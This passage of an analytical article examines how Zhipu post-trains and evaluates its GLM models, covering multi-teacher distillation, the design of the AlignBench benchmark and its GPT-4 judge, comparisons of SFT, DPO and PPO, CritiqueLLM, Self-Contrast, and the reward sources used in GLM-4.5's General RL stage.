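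The average of A(t) over the tokens that the student might write at a given point is minus the KL divergence between student and teacher. Zhipu had therefore brought back a form of the KL penalty, which it had left out of reasoning training to speed up improvement. This version addresses the weaknesses that let ChatGLM lose its ability to produce JSON. The prompts come from the training data for the skill in question, the reference is a model that was good at that skill, and no competing reward can outweigh the correction.

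If the student starts as the General RL model, as the order of stages implies, its predictions initially match those of the General RL teacher exactly. That teacher therefore has no effect until learning from the reasoning teacher starts to change how the student chats.

The main text of the GLM-5 report gives no scores from before and after the distillation stage. It compares the finished model with GLM-4.7, but the two differ in many other ways, so the comparisons can't show how much ability the model lost in earlier stages or how much distillation restored.

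Other developers have reported similar problems. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes a model trained in a carefully ordered series of reinforcement-learning stages, which reduced forgetting but didn't eliminate it. Some training with checkable rewards shortened the model's reasoning and could hurt its mathematics, much as in Zhipu's output-length experiment. RLHF could also weaken instruction following. The developers also distilled from earlier copies of the model, choosing the copy that had scored best in each category. According to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026), DeepSeek-V4 also uses several teachers, but compares probabilities across the whole vocabulary instead of only for the token the student wrote.

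Distillation can itself cause forgetting if a model learns from one teacher after another. *Replay for LLM Continual Learning with Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026) measured this in a model trained on logic, then mathematics, then code. During the code stage, its score on one logic test fell from 43.24 to 30.55. Its score on another test fell mainly because it less often wrote its answer on a line that the grading program could read, which is closer to ChatGLM's trouble with JSON than to a loss of reasoning. Training the model to also imitate its previous version raised its average score. GLM-5's method should be less prone to forgetting because it mixes prompts for different teachers in the same stage.

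Zhipu appears to have combined the two approaches for GLM-5.2. According to the cloud company ThakiCloud, Z.ai reported merging more than ten experts into the final model in about two days, using a process it calls OPD. In research papers, OPD usually stands for on-policy distillation, but ThakiCloud could not confirm that Z.ai uses the term this way. ThakiCloud's account also omits scores for the separate experts, so it does not show how much of each expert's ability the final model kept.

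## Measuring alignment in Chinese

Zhipu relied mainly on AlignBench to measure whether its models' essays, advice and similar answers in Chinese had improved. AlignBench has 683 questions, and GPT-4 marks the answers because a program that can find a missing bracket in JSON can't judge this kind of writing. Liu, Lei and colleagues (2023) explain in *AlignBench* that they needed a new test because Chinese benchmarks such as C-Eval consisted of exam questions, which barely distinguished a chat model from one that had only learned to predict text. The existing tests of open-ended answers were in English.

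### Choosing the questions

The questions came from requests to an online chat service and from difficult problems that researchers wrote. The main text doesn't name the service, but the appendix calls it "our" service, so it was presumably ChatGLM. The team sorted users' requests into eight categories.

| Category | Typical content | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Professional knowledge | Physics, law, music, medicine | 124 |
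| Role play | Acting as a celebrity, a relative or a tutor | 116 |
| Mathematics | School arithmetic to calculus | 112 |
| Logical reasoning | Puzzles and proofs | 92 |
| Writing | Emails, poems, legal documents | 75 |
| Fundamental language | Translation, summaries, extracting facts | 68 |
| Advanced Chinese | Characters, idioms, sarcasm, history | 58 |
| Open questions | Advice and opinions | 38 |

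Each question in AlignBench had to set the model a task, express it clearly, be hard for most models, and be "safe and insensitive". The last rule removes the requests on which developers disagree most about what an aligned model should do. It probably excludes, for example, requests for help getting past a phone's lock screen and questions about disputed events in Chinese history. AlignBench therefore measures whether answers are correct, useful and well written. Zhipu tests safety separately, with SafetyBench.

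The clarity rule excludes vague requests, as the filter on ChatGLM's training prompts did, so the test shows little about how a model handles a user who hasn't explained what they want.

Next, three chat models of the time (GPT-3.5, ChatGLM and iFlytek's Spark) answered every question, GPT-4 scored the answers, and the team dropped the half of the questions with the highest average scores. This puts those three models at a slight disadvantage, because the filter keeps questions they happened to answer badly. A model that is exactly as good as ChatGLM overall but makes different mistakes will tend to score higher than ChatGLM on the remaining questions.

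Each question also needed a reference answer. In a trial, annotators struggled to write good answers from scratch, so GPT-4 drafted them and people corrected the drafts. For questions that depend on knowledge, which make up 66.5% of the set, annotators searched the web and recorded the URLs and passages they relied on.

In one published example, the question is whether the clarinet and the soprano saxophone are in the same key. The annotator quoted a Chinese online encyclopedia, which lists clarinets in B-flat, A and C and the soprano saxophone in B-flat. The reference answer is therefore that the keys differ. But the most common clarinet is also in B-flat, so a model that answered "usually yes" could lose marks for a defensible answer. Web evidence makes a reference answer easier to check, but someone still has to interpret the evidence.

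### How GPT-4 marks an answer

GPT-4 receives the question, the reference and the model's answer. It first compares the answer with the reference and explains any shortcomings. Then it gives a mark from 1 to 10 on each of several criteria, and finally an overall mark, using these bands:

- 1–2: irrelevant, seriously wrong or harmful
- 3–4: no serious errors, but poor and unhelpful
- 5–6: meets the basic need but is weak on some criteria
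- 7–8: about as good as the reference
- 9–10: clearly better than the reference

The instructions set the reference answer's score at 8. They also tell GPT-4 to give the most weight to factual correctness and whether the answer meets the user's needs. The other criteria depend on the task. GPT-4 judges mathematics and logic answers on coherence and completeness, factual answers on clarity and completeness, and writing and role play on coherence, creativity and "richness". For open questions, it considers creativity and whether the advice is feasible and responsible.

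Liu and colleagues hoped that separate criteria would stop GPT-4 from rewarding length. In their example, a model had to integrate xⁿ from 0 to 1, which equals 1/(n+1). The model worked through n = 1 to 5, guessed a wrong formula and then claimed to prove it. With an ordinary grading prompt, GPT-4 called this a small error and gave the answer 7. With the new prompt, it gave 2 for correctness, 6 for coherence and a much fairer 3 overall.

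In another example, a model asked when the modern Olympics began correctly answered 1896, but added that more than 30 countries took part, when the real number was 13. The reference answer contained only the year, so GPT-4, which was grading the response, could not use it to check the number. GPT-4 praised the extra background and gave the response a 9, a score meant for answers clearly better than the reference. A plain "1896" would have matched the reference and received about 8, so the false detail probably raised the score.

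GPT-4 also relied on incorrect references. While checking the set, the team found one that named Japan as the country bordering China with the highest GDP. GPT-4 marked down an answer of India for contradicting the reference, although it gave the same answer when the team asked it directly.

Some of the preference for length is deliberate. "Richness" covers depth, detailed explanations and examples, and Liu and colleagues describe good answers to open questions as long, detailed and highly relevant. These criteria are reasonable if users want such answers, but they also let a model gain marks in those categories by writing more.

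### How closely the marks match people's

To validate the method, the team sampled 400 questions and collected answers from eight models, 3,200 answers in all. People who could see the reference answer rated each response from 1 to 5. The team compared these ratings with GPT-4's scores under three prompts: a general prompt adapted from MT-Bench, the same approach with scoring bands added, and the full AlignBench method with separate criteria.

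| Measure of agreement | General prompt | With scoring bands | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation on individual questions | 0.618 | 0.628 | 0.638 |
| Agreement on which of two answers is better | 75.1% | 72.4% | 75.3% |
| Correlation of the models' average scores | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.998 |

The first row shows how well GPT-4's scores for the eight answers to each question correlate with people's ratings, averaged over all the questions. The second row shows how often GPT-4 and people agree on which of two answers is better, leaving out ties, so guessing would give 50%. The full method did best on both, but only narrowly. It agreed with people on two more pairs per thousand than the general prompt did. The scoring bands by themselves made agreement on pairs worse, but they stopped GPT-4 from giving 9s and 10s much more often than people would.

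The new method helped more with explanations. People preferred GPT-4's written reasons from the full method to those from the general prompt in 58.3% of cases, not counting ties. Better explanations can help a developer find out what went wrong in an answer.

The near-perfect correlations in the last row come from an easy test. The eight models ranged from GPT-4 to a 7-billion-parameter Chinese version of Llama 2, which are nearly four points apart on the full benchmark, so any sensible judge would rank them correctly. Comparing one model before and after RLHF is much harder, because the two versions may differ by less than half a point.

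Agreement also varied by category. GPT-4 and people chose the same answer 81.7% of the time for advanced Chinese and 80.3% for professional knowledge, but only 69.7% for writing and 67.9% for open questions. GPT-4 is therefore least reliable as a judge in the categories that depend most on taste. Liu and colleagues don't report how often the human raters agreed with each other, so it is unclear how reliable GPT-4 could be.

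Zhipu later saw the same contrast in a different kind of test. For *GLM-5*, an AI agent clicked through web pages that models had built and checked them against a list of requirements. It agreed with human experts on 94% of 130 items, and the disagreements were mostly about how good the pages looked.

### What the overall score counts

The overall AlignBench score is not the average over 683 questions. It is the mean of two averages, one for reasoning (mathematics and logic) and one for language (the other six categories):

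overall = ½ × (mathematics + logic)/2 + ½ × (sum of the six language categories)/6

Mathematics and logic therefore count for a quarter each, and every other category for a twelfth. These two reasoning categories contain 30% of the questions but determine half the score. One logic question affects the score about four times as much as one professional knowledge question.

A model could gain one point in mathematics, lose one point each in writing and role play, and still get a higher score for "Chinese alignment". This weighting is defensible, since a wrong solution is useless however well it is written. But the score combines reasoning with skills such as writing and role play, which a developer would want to measure separately. This is presumably why Zhipu's researchers left the reasoning questions out of their scaling study.

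### SFT, DPO and PPO compared

Hou and colleagues used AlignBench to test whether RLHF had improved ChatGLM. The table shows the 32B model's scores. The last column, calculated from those scores, gives each category's contribution to the difference between the SFT and PPO models.

| Category | SFT | DPO | PPO | Contribution to PPO's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 5.42 | 5.60 | 6.02 | +0.15 |
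| Open questions | 7.13 | 8.34 | 8.18 | +0.09 |
| Role play | 7.38 | 8.17 | 7.96 | +0.05 |
| Fundamental language | 6.53 | 6.87 | 7.06 | +0.04 |
| Writing | 7.45 | 7.97 | 7.92 | +0.04 |
| Advanced Chinese | 6.62 | 6.41 | 6.97 | +0.03 |
| Mathematics | 5.87 | 6.12 | 5.85 | 0.00 |
| Professional knowledge | 7.47 | 7.27 | 7.27 | −0.02 |
| **Overall** | **6.37** | **6.68** | **6.75** | **+0.38** |

Both methods helped. For comparison, GPT-3.5 scored 6.08 and the version of GPT-4 used as the judge scored 7.53. Liu and colleagues reported those two scores, and they let models choose tokens more randomly for creative tasks than for factual ones. ChatGLM always chose the most likely token, which Hou and colleagues say usually lowers scores slightly but makes them more stable.

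Open questions improved most, by 1.05 points with PPO and 1.21 with DPO. This is the smallest category, where GPT-4's judgments agreed least with people's and the benchmark's designers expected good answers to be long. RLHF had made the 32B model's answers longer, and DPO, which had the larger gain, lengthened them more. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that length may explain part of the improvement in creative writing. It may also explain part of the improvement on open questions.

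The researchers link their reward model's weakness in mathematics and logic to human preferences, which depend more on style and formatting than on careful reasoning. The flat mathematics score fits this explanation, but the logic score doesn't, because it rose by 0.60, more than the score for either writing or role play. Because of the weighting, logic accounts for 40% of the overall gain.

The explanation fits the smaller model even less well. PPO raised ChatGLM-6B's overall score from 4.58 to 4.90, with the largest gains in professional knowledge (4.80 to 5.93) and mathematics (2.71 to 3.57). Role play fell from 6.34 to 6.16. These changes are almost the reverse of the pattern in the 32B model, so either the two models had different things to learn or some of the changes are noise.

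Hou and colleagues give no margins of error, but a rough estimate is possible if we assume that the change in score on a single question has a standard deviation of 2 points. Chance would then typically move the average for the 38 open questions by about 0.3, the average for the 124 professional-knowledge questions by about 0.2, and the overall score by about 0.09. On that assumption, the overall gain of 0.38 and the gain on open questions are real, but the drop in professional knowledge may be due to chance.

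PPO's 0.07-point lead over DPO could also be due to chance. The lead depends partly on how the questions are weighted, and would be 0.03 points if they all counted equally. DPO scored higher in mathematics, writing, open questions and role play, while PPO scored higher in logic, fundamental language and advanced Chinese. Since PPO took far more resources to run, these results only weakly support choosing it.

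RLHF brought similar gains in other models. DeepSeek-67B-Chat's score, for example, rose from 6.43 to 6.69 after DPO. It improved most in advanced Chinese and role play, but its logic score fell.

### People's choices between SFT and PPO

Hou and colleagues also asked people to compare the 32B model before and after PPO. The internal test set had 400 Chinese instructions, 50 in each of eight areas. Two evaluators judged each pair of answers and could declare a tie. The rules for ties were deliberately lenient, so a win meant one answer was clearly better.

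| Area | PPO better | Tie | SFT better | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creative writing | 40% | 52% | 8% | +32 |
| Role play | 42% | 42% | 16% | +26 |
| Knowledge | 36% | 50% | 14% | +22 |
| Programming | 22% | 72% | 6% | +16 |
| Semantic extraction | 30% | 50% | 20% | +10 |
| Multilingual | 32% | 44% | 24% | +8 |
| Logic | 20% | 64% | 16% | +4 |
| Mathematics | 16% | 70% | 14% | +2 |
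| **Overall** | **30%** | **55%** | **15%** | **+15** |

The paper's abstract describes this as 15% more wins, meaning 15 percentage points. The PPO model won twice as often as the SFT model, roughly 119 times to 59, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. In most comparisons, though, a user would have noticed no clear difference.

The results for individual areas are much less certain. PPO won 8 comparisons and lost 7 in mathematics, and won 10 and lost 8 in logic. The narrow margin in logic makes the large rise in PPO's AlignBench logic score look doubtful, although the two tests used different questions.

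The most interesting disagreement between the human evaluations and the AlignBench scores is on knowledge. People preferred the PPO model's answers by 36% to 14%, but its AlignBench score for professional knowledge fell from 7.47 to 7.27. GPT-4 scored the answers against a reference with web evidence. If the human evaluators had no such reference, they may have favored answers that were fuller and more confident but no more accurate. Hou and colleagues don't say whether the evaluators looked up facts.

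Programming improved more than the researchers expected, given that their reward model had trouble finding errors in code. They attribute this to the test, which mostly asked for practical guidance, such as how to set up the Python package Anaconda on Linux. A model can win that comparison by giving clearer instructions, without getting better at programming.

Hou and colleagues argue that human evaluation is less likely to be biased if the rules are clear. It does avoid bias from GPT-4's preferences, but people also tend to prefer longer answers, so length may still have affected the results. Hou and colleagues also don't report how they combined the two evaluators' verdicts, whether the evaluators knew which model had written which answer, or whether the evaluators had also labelled the training data. If the evaluators had labelled that data, the test would partly measure how well the model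 had learned those particular annotators' preferences.

### GLM-4 draws level with GPT-4 Turbo

By June 2024 Zhipu was using AlignBench to compare its flagship with the best American models. Zeng and colleagues used version 1.1, which has better references, especially for knowledge questions. Nearly all models score slightly lower on it. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo dropped from 8.01 to 7.90.

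The May version of GLM-4 scored 8.00. The report describes this as the highest overall score, but the April version of GPT-4 Turbo also scored 8.00. The language averages below are recalculated from the six category scores.

| | GLM-4, January 2024 | GLM-4, May 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo, April 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 7.20 | 7.89 | 8.32 |
| Logical reasoning | 7.20 | 7.95 | 7.67 |
| Average of the six language categories | 8.12 | 8.09 | 8.01 |
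| Advanced Chinese | 8.19 | 7.86 | 7.57 |
| **Overall** | **7.66** | **8.00** | **8.00** |

Between January and May, GLM-4's overall score rose by 0.34 points, entirely because of gains in mathematics and logic. Its language average fell very slightly, and its score in advanced Chinese, the category most specific to the language, fell by 0.33. The category scores show that GLM-4 became better at reasoning and stayed about the same at everything else, so the rise in its overall score is not evidence that it became better aligned with Chinese users.

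These results also show that scores are nearing the benchmark's practical upper limit. GPT-4 drafted the reference answers in 2023, and they score 8 by definition. By mid-2024, two models averaged 8. To score much higher, a model has to give clearly better answers than the reference on most questions, and the judge has to identify them as better, which is difficult when it relies mainly on the reference to grade them.

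### Scoring GLM-4.5 by hand

AlignBench is not among the general chat benchmarks in *GLM-4.5*, which cover knowledge (MMLU and SimpleQA), following instructions (IFEval and SysBench) and conversations over several turns (MultiChallenge). None of these measures whether an answer in Chinese is well written or gives good advice. AlignBench is also missing from the main comparison in *GLM-5*, where the only specifically Chinese test, BrowseComp-ZH, measures how well a model finds information on the Chinese web. The GLM-5 team also evaluated general abilities in five everyday scenarios.

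For GLM-4.5, Zhipu went back to human judgement, reasoning that models can overfit established benchmarks. The team collected 660 real user prompts in seven categories and removed any that raised privacy or safety concerns. For factual questions, it wrote down the correct answers. One evaluator read three models' answers in random order and scored each from 0 to 10. The evaluator didn't see the reasoning that GLM-4.5 and DeepSeek-R1 generate before they answer.

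| Language | Prompts | GLM-4.5 | DeepSeek-R1-0528 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 392 | 8.66 | 8.62 | 8.13 |
| Chinese | 108 | 8.37 | 8.05 | 7.03 |
| Other languages | 160 | 8.49 | 8.27 | 6.63 |

This design has some advantages over the 2024 test. The models come from different companies, the order is random, and the evaluator has correct answers to check against. The same person also scores all the answers in a batch, so no model benefits from a more generous marker. But each comparison then depends on one person's taste, and the report doesn't include scores from a second evaluator to show how much that matters.

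There are only 108 Chinese prompts, so GLM-4.5's lead of 0.32 points over DeepSeek-R1 is suggestive at best. If the difference between the two models' scores on a prompt has a standard deviation of 2 points, chance would typically shift the average by about 0.2. GLM-4.5's lead of 1.34 points over Kimi K2 is much too large to be explained by a shift of that size. GLM-4.5 beat DeepSeek-R1 in six of the seven Chinese categories, with its largest lead on factual questions (8.66 to 7.89), and lost narrowly in mathematics (7.68 to 7.76). However, each category averages only about 15 Chinese prompts.

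The test also can't show the effect of GLM-4.5's alignment training, because it doesn't include an earlier version of the model. The 2024 paper compared the same model before and after RLHF. For GLM-4.5, Zhipu published a comparison with competitors, which is more useful to customers but less useful for judging whether the training on human preferences worked.

### Is AlignBench a fair yardstick?

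Zhipu wrote AlignBench, the test it then used to announce its own progress. Six of the eleven researchers on the ChatGLM-RLHF paper also worked on AlignBench, and the test's questions apparently came from Zhipu's own users. A model trained on similar requests could therefore score well without being better for other people.

The ranking in the original paper doesn't look rigged. Zhipu's best model came third with 6.24, behind two versions of GPT-4 and just ahead of Baidu's Ernie Bot at 6.14, even though the difficulty filter had worked against ChatGLM. The team also released the questions, the grading code and the models' answers, so anyone can rerun the test or dispute a reference answer. Liu and colleagues report that the developers of Qwen, DeepSeek, Yi, Baichuan and Abab adopted the test, which competitors would have had little reason to do if it obviously favored Zhipu.

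These developers' adoption of the benchmark is good evidence against favoritism, but it doesn't show that the scores measure what users want. They all inherited the same judge, weighting and exclusion of sensitive questions. Because the questions are public, they could also end up in training data, by accident or on purpose.

*COIG-P* (2025), from the research groups M-A-P and 2077AI, describes about a million Chinese preference pairs that language models labelled without human annotators. The team took inspiration from AlignBench's categories when choosing what to collect, then used AlignBench as its main measure of success, which is a subtler form of training for the test. Training on the pairs raised the scores of several models by 2% to 12%, but some of that improvement may be specific to the kinds of question on the test.

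The same project shows how strongly the scores depend on the judge. To save money, the team replaced the original judge, GPT-4, with GPT-4o. ChatGLM3-6B's score fell from 4.97 in the original paper to 3.46, and GPT-4o itself scored only 6.93. An AlignBench score therefore means little unless the judge is named, and it isn't safe to compare scores across papers. The lower scores suggest that a stricter judge could again leave models room to improve on the ageing questions. *TaP* (2025), a project on generating preference data, also used GPT-4o as the judge, to compare datasets for supervised fine-tuning. AlignBench is probably now most useful for comparing versions of small models under one judge, since the questions are still hard enough for them.

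Judge models may also favor models from their own developer. The clearest evidence comes from Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which a language model compares answers with those of a baseline model. *RLBFF* (2025) reports that OpenAI's models took the top seven places when GPT-4.1 was the judge. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came out only slightly ahead of the small GPT-4.1-mini, although people voting on the Chatbot Arena website ranked them 1st and 34th in September 2025.

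If GPT-4 has a similar bias on AlignBench, where it also drafted the reference answers, GLM-4 is better than its tie with GPT-4 Turbo suggests. The bias matters less when comparing the SFT, DPO and PPO models, since all three are versions of ChatGLM. It would distort that comparison only if RLHF had made ChatGLM write more like GPT-4.

Newer tests still have these problems. In March 2026, *Nemotron-Cascade 2* listed Arena-Hard 2.0, which has 750 prompts from real users, as its test of alignment with human preferences. GPT-4.1 was the judge, and the developers reported the scores without the optional correction for style.

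## The general reinforcement-learning stage of GLM-4.5 and GLM-5

Zhipu uses language models as judges in training as well as in testing. Their verdicts make up part of the reward in General RL, the last stage of GLM-4.5's post-training. By then the team had distilled its separate experts into one model. It used General RL to improve that model's answers overall, strengthen a few skills and remove remaining faults. According to *GLM-4.5*, the stage has four parts:

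| Part | Purpose | Where the reward comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Holistic RL | Better answers to many kinds of request | A reward model trained on human preferences, and language models that apply scoring rubrics |
| Instruction Following RL | Answers that meet every condition in a request | Rules, a reward model and a critique model |
| Function Calling RL | Correct use of tools | A match with an annotated call, or a completed task |
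| Pathology RL | Fewer rare faults, such as mixed languages | Penalties for the fault |

Suppose a user asks for a three-day Beijing itinerary that costs under 5,000 and is at most 300 characters long. A program can count the characters exactly, but it can't assess whether the trip would be pleasant or exhausting. A reward model can estimate which of two plans people would prefer, but it outputs only a number and may overrate long answers. A language model used as a judge can add up the prices and explain that the plan is over budget, and it is cheaper than a human annotator, but it may get the sum wrong.

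Zhipu combines these signals so that each can make up for the others' weaknesses, which works only if their errors differ. If the reward model and the judge both score long answers too highly, averaging their scores does not remove the bias.

### Earlier work on replacing annotators

The GLM-4.5 team doesn't name its judge models. Zhipu had been looking for substitutes for human labels since 2023. Zeng and colleagues list ChatGLM-Math among the techniques behind the ChatGLM family. ChatGLM-Math selects mathematics training data using the model's own critiques instead of manual annotation.

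A more general precedent is the judge model that Ke, Wen and colleagues describe in *CritiqueLLM* (2023). They built it at Tsinghua and Zhipu by fine-tuning ChatGLM3-6B on critiques from GPT-4:

1. The researchers gathered questions in ten categories, based mainly on AlignBench's, and collected answers from ten chat models.
2. They took GPT-4's answer to each question as a reference, after people had checked it and corrected it where necessary.
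3. GPT-4 compared each answer with the reference, scored it and explained the score.
4. GPT-4 then rewrote these critiques. One kind of rewrite turned the critiques of two answers into a verdict on which was better. Another removed all mention of the reference but kept the specific criticisms.
5. To produce verdicts that don't mention a reference, GPT-4 can do the two rewrites in either order. The researchers tried both orders and discarded the 7.7% of cases in which the verdicts differed.

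This left about 36,000 training examples. Discarding contradictory verdicts improved the judge's pairwise comparisons, but this filter can't detect errors in the original critique, because the comparisons in both orders start from that critique.

The rewriting also leaves a small model with a difficult task. Suppose the reference notes that the Forbidden City closes on Mondays, and GPT-4 criticizes an itinerary for scheduling a visit then. The rewritten critique keeps this point, so CritiqueLLM learns to make similarly specific criticisms, but without a reference it has to supply the opening hours itself.

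The results fit this explanation. The table shows how strongly each judge's scores correlated with people's ratings on AlignBench, both for individual answers and for the average scores of eight chat models.

| Judge | Answers, with reference | Answers, without reference | Model averages, with reference | Model averages, without reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.629 | 0.523 | 0.995 | 0.997 |
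| CritiqueLLM | 0.555 | 0.366 | 0.995 | 0.954 |
| ChatGPT | 0.443 | 0.292 | 0.955 | 0.778 |
| ChatGLM3-6B, untrained as a judge | 0.223 | 0.159 | 0.790 | 0.544 |

CritiqueLLM ranks whole models almost as well as GPT-4. But reinforcement learning needs a judge that can compare individual answers to the same prompt, and CritiqueLLM is clearly weaker at this. When picking the better of two answers without a reference, CritiqueLLM matched human judgments 58.8% of the time, compared with 70.3% for GPT-4. A verdict counted only if it stayed the same after the researchers swapped the order of the answers.

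Training on written explanations made the judge more accurate. When Ke and colleagues removed them from the training data, the judge's agreement with people on pairs of responses, measured with a reference answer, fell from 70.6% to 60.2%. This is a good argument for judges that write a critique before giving a score, even though they cost more to run than an ordinary reward model.

The researchers also had ChatGPT revise its answers using critiques from different judge models, with GPT-4 scoring the results. CritiqueLLM's critiques raised the average score from 6.39 to 6.53, and GPT-4's raised it to 6.55. But logical reasoning scores fell from 5.32 to 5.14 with CritiqueLLM's critiques and to 4.46 with GPT-4's. CritiqueLLM had made misleading comments on the reasoning, which suggests that when the correct answer is known, it is a better guide than a judge model's critique.

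Ke and colleagues acknowledge that their judge model may favor text from models built on the same base model. They recommend using several judges with different base models. If GLM models judge GLM-4.5 during training, the reward could reinforce tendencies shared by the judges and GLM-4.5.

Self-Contrast, another of the techniques listed for GLM-4, uses no judge at all. Liu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Extensive Self-Contrast Enables Feedback-Free Language Model Alignment*, start with the answer from the SFT data and treat it as the good example. The SFT model then writes 32 more answers to the same prompt. An embedding model, which represents the meaning of a text as a list of numbers, measures how similar each one is to the SFT answer. In the main experiments on general chat, the researchers kept the least similar quarter and used up to 16 answers of this kind as bad examples for DPO.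 (For the runs with 16, they generated 64 answers.)

The method relies on the assumption that good answers resemble one another, while bad ones vary. This is plausible for an arithmetic problem, where every correct solution reaches the same result, but less convincing for a Beijing itinerary. If the SFT answer is built around museums, the method may treat a good plan for exploring old neighbourhoods as a bad example because it looks so different.

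If the assumption holds, extra bad examples can partly replace extra preference pairs. Let σ₁² be the variance in the training updates that comes from good answers, and σ₂² the variance from bad ones. If the two are uncorrelated, the average update from one good answer and *m* bad ones has this variance:

σ₁² + σ₂²/m

With *l* ordinary pairs, each with its own good answer, the variance is (σ₁² + σ₂²)/l. If σ₁² is 1 and σ₂² is 9, one good answer with 16 bad ones gives a variance of about 1.56, the same as 6.4 ordinary pairs. Adding more bad answers can't bring the variance below that of 10 ordinary pairs, because the noise from the single good answer remains.

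In tests on Mistral-7B, Self-Contrast beat standard DPO. On the Nectar dataset, the SFT model scored 6.78 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a chat benchmark. Standard DPO raised this to 7.22, and Self-Contrast raised it to 7.28 with one bad example per prompt and 7.41 with 16. Self-Contrast needed no new comparisons, but it still benefited from earlier ones because Nectar contains ranked answers and the researchers used the top-ranked answer to each prompt as the good example.

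The least similar answers are more likely to be bad, but they may be so obviously bad or irrelevant that the model learns little from them. In the experiments, restricting the selection too narrowly to these answers lowered the MT-Bench score even as the labels became more accurate.

The GLM-4.5 team doesn't mention Self-Contrast, a method that works without feedback, in its account of General RL. The team kept human preferences as one source of reward and added judges.

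### Holistic RL

Holistic RL covers the broadest range of requests. Its roughly 5,000 prompts fall into 7 main categories, 33 subcategories and 139 narrower subcategories, with an average of about 36 prompts in each of the narrowest. The prompt set is small, but in Zhipu's 2024 scaling study, adding prompts brought little benefit, so the emphasis on variety makes sense.

For the human part of the reward, Zhipu trains a reward model on annotators' choices between answers, much as it did for ChatGLM. For the model feedback, the team wrote separate scoring rubrics for prompts with an objectively correct answer and prompts without one. For example, the judging model can check whether an answer correctly gives 2008 as the year Beijing hosted the Summer Olympics, but it has to score a farewell note for a colleague on qualities such as warmth and tone.

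In an invented example, the reward model and the judge each score two answers to the Olympics question from 0 to 1. The first answer is just "2008". The reward model gives it 0.3 because it is so short, and the judge gives it 1. The second answer is detailed and well written but gives the year as 2010. It gets 0.8 from the reward model and 0 from the judge. With equal weights, the correct answer scores higher, by 0.65 to 0.40. If the reward model counts for 80%, the wrong answer scores higher, by 0.64 to 0.44. The ranking changes once the reward model's weight exceeds two-thirds.

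Zhipu doesn't report what weights it used or how it combined the scores. It may have added them, or it may have given no reward to any answer the judge marked wrong, however high its score from the reward model. The published description fits both methods, though they define a good answer differently.

The report also omits the reward model's size, its accuracy and the number of preference pairs used to train it. These figures would be at least as informative as those for ChatGLM, because the faults in a better chat model's answers are harder to spot. A reward model that could separate good ChatGLM answers from bad ones might do little better than chance at choosing between two strong answers from GLM-4.5.

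It is also unclear whether General RL used the KL penalty that the team left out of reasoning training. The penalty would be more useful in General RL because Holistic RL relies on learned rewards.

The team argues that combining human and model feedback makes the reward more reliable and expressive. This is reasonable, but *GLM-4.5* contains no ablation of Holistic RL. A useful ablation would compare the model before and after this training, and with versions trained on only human feedback and only model feedback.

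### Instruction Following RL

Many requests include conditions that an otherwise good answer can break. Zhipu sorted these conditions into 7 major and 151 minor types, including requirements on content and format, and then assembled difficult instructions that covered every type.

Suppose the user adds that the Beijing itinerary must have exactly three headings and no shopping. A program can count the headings and search for the word "shopping", but it would miss "an afternoon in the boutiques of Wangfujing", which a critique model can flag as a violation. The reward model can give a low score to a plan that meets both conditions but is barely readable. A policy trained only on the heading count could receive the full reward for writing nonsense under three headings.

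To test whether this training worked, Zhipu used *SysBench* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark from researchers at Peking University and Baichuan, another Chinese AI developer. It measures how well a model follows its system message, the standing instructions a developer gives it before a conversation begins. The researchers collected 500 system messages and wrote five user turns for each. In 549 of the 2,500 turns, the user's request conflicts with the system message, and the model should follow the system message.

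GPT-4o grades each answer against a checklist written by people, and its grades match human grades more than 94% of the time. Zhipu reports the instruction satisfaction rate, which is the share of turns in which the answer meets every relevant condition, with no partial credit. Turns have 2.38 conditions on average.

During training with GRPO, the SysBench score rose along with the reward, and the team saw no clear evidence of reward hacking in roughly 1,000 steps. The SysBench gains are better evidence of real improvement than a rising reward alone, because a policy that only exploited flaws in its reward would be unlikely to keep improving on a separate test.

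However, the run left out all the other General RL tasks. In the full stage, the policy is also trained to score well on the reward model from Holistic RL, which might give higher scores to headings and extra detail even when an instruction forbids them. The published curve can't show how the model handles that conflict. Like the training, SysBench scores answers on whether they meet conditions, so it might not detect answers that follow every instruction but have become dull or repetitive.

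A thousand steps may also be too few to reveal a problem. In ByteDance's experiments, test scores peaked only after about 3,500 steps, although the training setups differ too much for a direct comparison. Zhipu credits its mixture of feedback with reducing reward hacking, but it doesn't report a run that used only one kind.

The finished GLM-4.5 scored 81.0% on SysBench. Qin and colleagues had measured 65.5% for the May 2024 version of GLM-4, with 67.5% on compatible requests and 58.5% on conflicting ones. The two models differ in much more than Instruction Following RL, so it is unclear how much of the 15.5-point gain came from that training. The eight competing models in Zhipu's comparison scored similarly, between 79.0% and 83.3%.

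### Function Calling RL

For tasks with a clear procedure, annotators record the correct tool call at each step. The model sees the task and the earlier calls, then has to produce the next one. In the formula below, a(t) is the model's call at step t and a\*(t) is the annotated one:

reward = 1 if a(t) has the correct format and exactly matches a\*(t); otherwise 0

To illustrate its call format, Zhipu uses a request made on 26 June 2024 for the next day's weather in Beijing and Shanghai. The description of the weather function asks for the city's name in Chinese and the date as year, month and day. Suppose the annotated first call, in simplified notation, is `get_weather(city="北京", date="2024-06-27")`. The rule would then give these rewards:

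| The model's call | Reward | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `get_weather(city="北京", date="2024-06-27")` | 1 | Exact match |
| `get_weather(city="北京", date="2024-06-26")` | 0 | Today's date instead of tomorrow's |
| `get_weather(city="Beijing", date="2024-06-27")` | 0 | City not in Chinese |
| `get_weather(city="上海", date="2024-06-27")` | 0 | Shanghai before Beijing |

In Zhipu's illustration, the model writes "Beijing" in English, perhaps because the team translated the example for the paper. That answer would receive no reward under this annotation.

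If these are four attempts at the same prompt, their average reward is 0.25. GRPO pushes the policy towards the exact match and away from the other three by equal amounts. The penalty for the last call is harsh, since a user who wants both forecasts won't care which city the model looks up first. But the policy can't earn partial credit, and the rule teaches the model to get every field right.

A model that almost never succeeds learns little under such a strict rule. If it gets a call right 1% of the time and makes eight attempts, all eight fail in 92% of cases. The rewards are then identical, so GRPO provides no training signal. The model therefore needs the earlier fine-tuning on tool use so that some of its attempts succeed during reinforcement learning.

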